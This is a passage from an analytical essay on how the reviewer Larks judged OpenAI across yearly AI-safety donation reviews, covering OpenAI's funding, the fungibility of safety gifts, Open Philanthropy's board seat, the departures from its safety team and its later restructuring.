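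The 2020 edition also covered a paper by Tom Henighan and colleagues on how performance improves with computing power. They found smooth improvement in several domains, with no sign of a limit, and concluded that extra computing power should go toward bigger models rather than longer training. DeepMind researchers revised this advice in 2022, after finding that the large models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size. Evidence that bigger models keep getting better is very useful to a rival deciding whether to invest. Publishing it was closer to the kind of openness Larks objected to than releasing GPT-2 was, yet Larks reported the result without asking whether OpenAI should have published it.

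Larks did object to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues, on a code-writing model, because it was capabilities research. The model was behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. It could write good code, but it tended to write bad code when the programmer's own code was bad. Larks saw a possible safety lesson in this, since a system may copy its user's mistakes even when it can do better.

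Larks had mixed feelings about the governance papers of these years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed ways for outsiders to check what AI developers claim, including changes in hardware and rewards for people who find faults. Larks thought one of the most notable things about it was how many institutions its authors came from. In 2021 researchers at FHI, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems. Larks worried that in practice whoever held the dominant view would decide what counted as true.

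By then OpenAI had moved away from the GPT-2 approach. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers, who at first had to apply, use it over the internet. Larks noted in the 2021 edition that anyone could now use the model, but users did not get a copy, which they could have altered and OpenAI could not have taken back. OpenAI did not release another general-purpose language model for download until August 2025. GPT-2 has since become easy to reproduce. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison quoted, reported that he had spent about three hours and $73 training a model that scored higher than GPT-2, which had cost roughly $43,000 to train.

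## Why Larks advised small donors to give elsewhere

Larks praised OpenAI's research for years but never advised anyone to donate to it, because of how OpenAI was funded and organised. These reasons changed very little, even as OpenAI turned from a charity with large pledges into a company selling access to GPT-3.

### The verdict in each edition

In 2016 Larks doubted that OpenAI was the best use of extra donations, because it apparently had pledges of $1 billion. Larks took a similar view of other new organisations, many of which had enough money to run for a few years, so donors could wait and see what research they produced. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had just opened at Berkeley with more than $5 million, and Larks wished it luck but did not donate.

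Donors gave OpenAI only about a seventh of the $1 billion they had pledged. In 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI said that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. On these figures, Larks was also wrong to write in 2018 that OpenAI's founding money came largely from Musk. The advice to give elsewhere still holds, because OpenAI raised far more than the roughly $13 million that MIRI spent in total from 2016 to 2019.

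Larks did not write the promised longer entry in 2017. Larks listed among the year's news that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and gained a seat on its board, but gave no advice about donating to OpenAI. In the conclusion, Larks complained that some of the organisations doing the best work were already well funded, which made things hard for an outside donor. Larks donated to MIRI and GCRI, and gave a much smaller amount to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive.

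The verdict took its lasting form in 2018. Larks thought it would be "difficult for individual donations to appreciably support their work" because OpenAI was well funded and its safety team was part of a larger organisation. Larks added that OpenAI could be an excellent place to apply for a job. In the coded conclusion, Larks wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and the Australian National University had all done good work, but didn't think relatively small donors could meaningfully support it.

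In 2019 Larks added two sentences of background, saying that OpenAI had begun as a non-profit with Musk's money and had since created "an unusual corporate structure" with a for-profit company in which Microsoft was investing $1 billion. (The structure was unusual because the non-profit controlled the company and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones.) Larks repeated the 2018 verdict word for word. In the coded conclusion, Larks changed "good work" to "excellent work" and removed the Australian university from the sentence.

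OpenAI's wealth also helped change where Larks gave that year. Larks decided to donate to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants, many of them to individuals and small projects. Larks thought access to these smaller recipients was especially valuable when so many of the best large organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, were in a strong financial position.

In 2021 the passage on OpenAI's finances was still word for word the same. Earlier in the entry, Larks added that the board had changed and most of the safety team had left. Larks also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in the review, because there were now many conflicts and Larks could not disclose them all.

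### Why the safety team's position mattered

Larks never explained why the safety team's place within OpenAI should discourage donors. Larks was most likely worried that a gift for safety research might only replace money that OpenAI would have spent on it anyway.

Larks had raised this worry about other groups, including the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German and Swiss charity that ran a research institute covered in the review. In 2018 Larks thought donors might fear that their gifts would end up supporting the charity's other causes. The charity replied that it now did almost nothing but AI work, and that earmarked gifts paid for its research on wild animals. A year later donors could not earmark gifts for the institute, but Larks was less concerned because the charity had little else to spend the money on. OpenAI had much more besides safety research to spend money on, since its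 main business was building more capable AI.

The wording of other entries fits this reading. Larks thought individuals would find it hard to "directly" support DeepMind or Google Brain, which were parts of Google and had no obvious use for a donation. For OpenAI and the Australian National University, Larks instead thought it would be hard to "appreciably" support them. Both could accept a donation, so the question was whether it would make a difference. Larks mainly cited the Australian researchers' position within the university, and did not suggest that they were rich.

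Larks did still give to groups within larger institutions, first to FHI, which was part of Oxford University, and later to CHAI, despite noting in 2016 that university affiliation can make money fungible. The difference may be that a university research centre raises much of its own money, so a gift to it replaces less of the university's money.

An invented example shows how much fungibility could matter. Suppose a donor gives OpenAI $10,000 for safety research, and OpenAI then shifts its own money until the total is divided as its managers prefer. If they want 10% of any extra money to go to safety, the gift adds $1,000 to safety research and $9,000 to other work. For a donor who thinks the other work is harmful, the gift is worse than nothing if a dollar of that work does more than a ninth as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good.

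Larks believed that progress in AI capabilities probably brought the danger closer, but never argued that donations to OpenAI would do harm by speeding up that progress. That argument would have applied to large donors too. Larks advised only small donors to give elsewhere, which suggests the main concern was that their donations would make too little difference rather than that they would do harm.

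### What a small gift could change

GCRI spent $250,000 in 2019, so a gift of $10,000 would have covered 4% of that year's spending, or about two weeks of work. The same gift is 0.001% of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, though the comparison is rough because that money was to be spent over several years.

Such percentages also reflect the size of the recipient more than the value of the gift. If OpenAI did 4,000 times as much good with $1 billion as GCRI did with $250,000, the average dollar would achieve the same at both. A $10,000 gift can also have value even though it is too small to hire anyone. If OpenAI hired another safety researcher for every extra $200,000, the gift would have about a one in twenty chance of leading to a hire, so on average it would be worth a twentieth of a researcher, just as it would be at a small charity.

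The case for donating depends on whether safety work is going undone for lack of money. This was fairly clearly true at GCRI, which had one full-time researcher in 2018 and wanted funds to move its part-time staff to full-time work. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would need billions of dollars, largely for computing power, but it created the for-profit company to raise them from investors. This made the case against donating to OpenAI stronger than it had been in 2018, because investors hoping for a return could replace whatever donors held back. Larks reported the new company but did not make this argument.

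Larks' decisions in 2019 show that need was only part of the test.

| Organisation | Runway | Larks' decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | 0.7 years | Planned to give, as one of few ways to fund technical safety work directly |
| GCRI | 1.2 years | Gave again, despite a drop in output |
| MIRI | 1.4 years | Did not give, mainly because of its secrecy |
| CHAI | 2.2 years | Gave again, for much the same reason as Ought |
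| FHI | No estimate | Did not give; doubted that it had a high need for funds |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | No estimate | Did not give; small donors could not meaningfully help |

Larks donated to CHAI even though it had more in reserve than the eighteen months Larks thought reasonable. Ample funding evidently did not disqualify a group that did technical safety research and could spend a gift on more of it. The safety team's position within OpenAI therefore mattered more to the verdict than Larks' brief mention of it suggests.

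Readers who commented on the first two editions did not challenge the verdict on OpenAI, though one pointed out that Larks had listed Amodei as working at DeepMind. Several wanted more support for GCRI. A commenter from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in both years that GCRI was badly placed to win large grants and had never had the chance to show what it could do with more money. This is nearly the opposite of the case against funding OpenAI. But when GCRI received more money, including a $250,000 donation in December 2018, its output fell. GCRI attributed the drop to the timing of publications and a new emphasis on quality. Larks accepted that this was possible and asked to see more output the next year.

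### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Open Philanthropy came to the opposite conclusion in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. By OpenAI's later figures, that was about a fifth of all donations to the non-profit. In its published explanation, it said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money itself. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance.

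This reasoning is compatible with Larks' advice and even gives it some support, because the case for the grant depended on a board seat, which someone donating $10,000 could not get. But it also shows that a well-funded organisation can still be worth funding for a donor large enough to ask for influence in return.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A year earlier Larks had called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI "painful to read", and said that analysts should not live with the people they assess. Larks did not make the same complaint about the OpenAI grant in 2017, although that grant was sixty times the $500,000 that followed the MIRI review.

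The board's later history suggests that the seat was worth less than it appeared. Larks noted in 2021 that Karnofsky had left and that Helen Toner, a researcher at a Washington think tank on security and technology, had joined. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Karnofsky may have had more success with quiet advice in earlier years, though outsiders have little way of telling.

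### The advice to work there

Larks thought that OpenAI could be "an excellent place to apply to work", and wrote much the same about DeepMind, Google Brain and FHI. Larks saw little use for a small donor's money at any of the four. FHI, for example, was in Larks' view short of talented people rather than cash. Skilled employees might help such places in ways that donors could not.

Larks gave too little argument for the advice to work at OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have hired someone else for the same job, so a new employee adds only the difference between their work and what that person would have done. Larks asked this kind of question about papers but not about jobs. Larks also did not distinguish between joining the safety team and helping to build more powerful models, and the second could do harm on Larks' own view of capabilities research. The advice is most convincing for someone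 who would do safety work that the next applicant would not.

Donating to OpenAI became harder to defend after members of its safety team left. OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020, days after Larks' review for that year came out, that Amodei and several colleagues were leaving. Larks reported in 2021 that most of the safety team had gone. Amodei and Chris Olah helped found a new company, Anthropic, while Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley.

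Larks wrote that the departures were "ostensibly" unrelated and not the result of problems at OpenAI, but did not find the stated motives entirely convincing. Larks wondered why these people couldn't do the safety work they wanted at OpenAI. Larks also noted that the company seemed to have had no replacements lined up, though it had since hired Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at DeepMind.

OpenAI's announcement had offered a partial answer, saying that the new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. In a 2024 interview Amodei said that it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. These explanations suggest that the safety team's position at OpenAI was a problem for some of its members as well as for donors. Larks did not draw that conclusion, and left the line about an excellent place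 to work unchanged. A depleted team may need a good recruit more, but the recruit would have had fewer experienced colleagues and perhaps less influence.

Larks described Anthropic as "highly safety aligned" and gave readers nearly the same advice about it as about OpenAI. As a well-funded, for-profit start-up, it would probably neither need nor want donations, but it could be a good place to work. Anthropic's first publication appeared one day too late for the 2021 review, so Larks judged the company by its founders rather than its research. By then some of the charities were also much richer. MIRI had about five years of spending in reserve and CHAI about six, so OpenAI was less unusual in having little need for small donations.

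Later events supported the concern about the safety team's position. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Leike resigned that month, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and moved to Anthropic. Donors could not have solved this problem, because OpenAI had the computing power and chose to use it for other things.

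OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. Its non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. At the time of the change, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, equal to eleven million gifts of $10,000. The foundation has also become a major donor, committing $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI.
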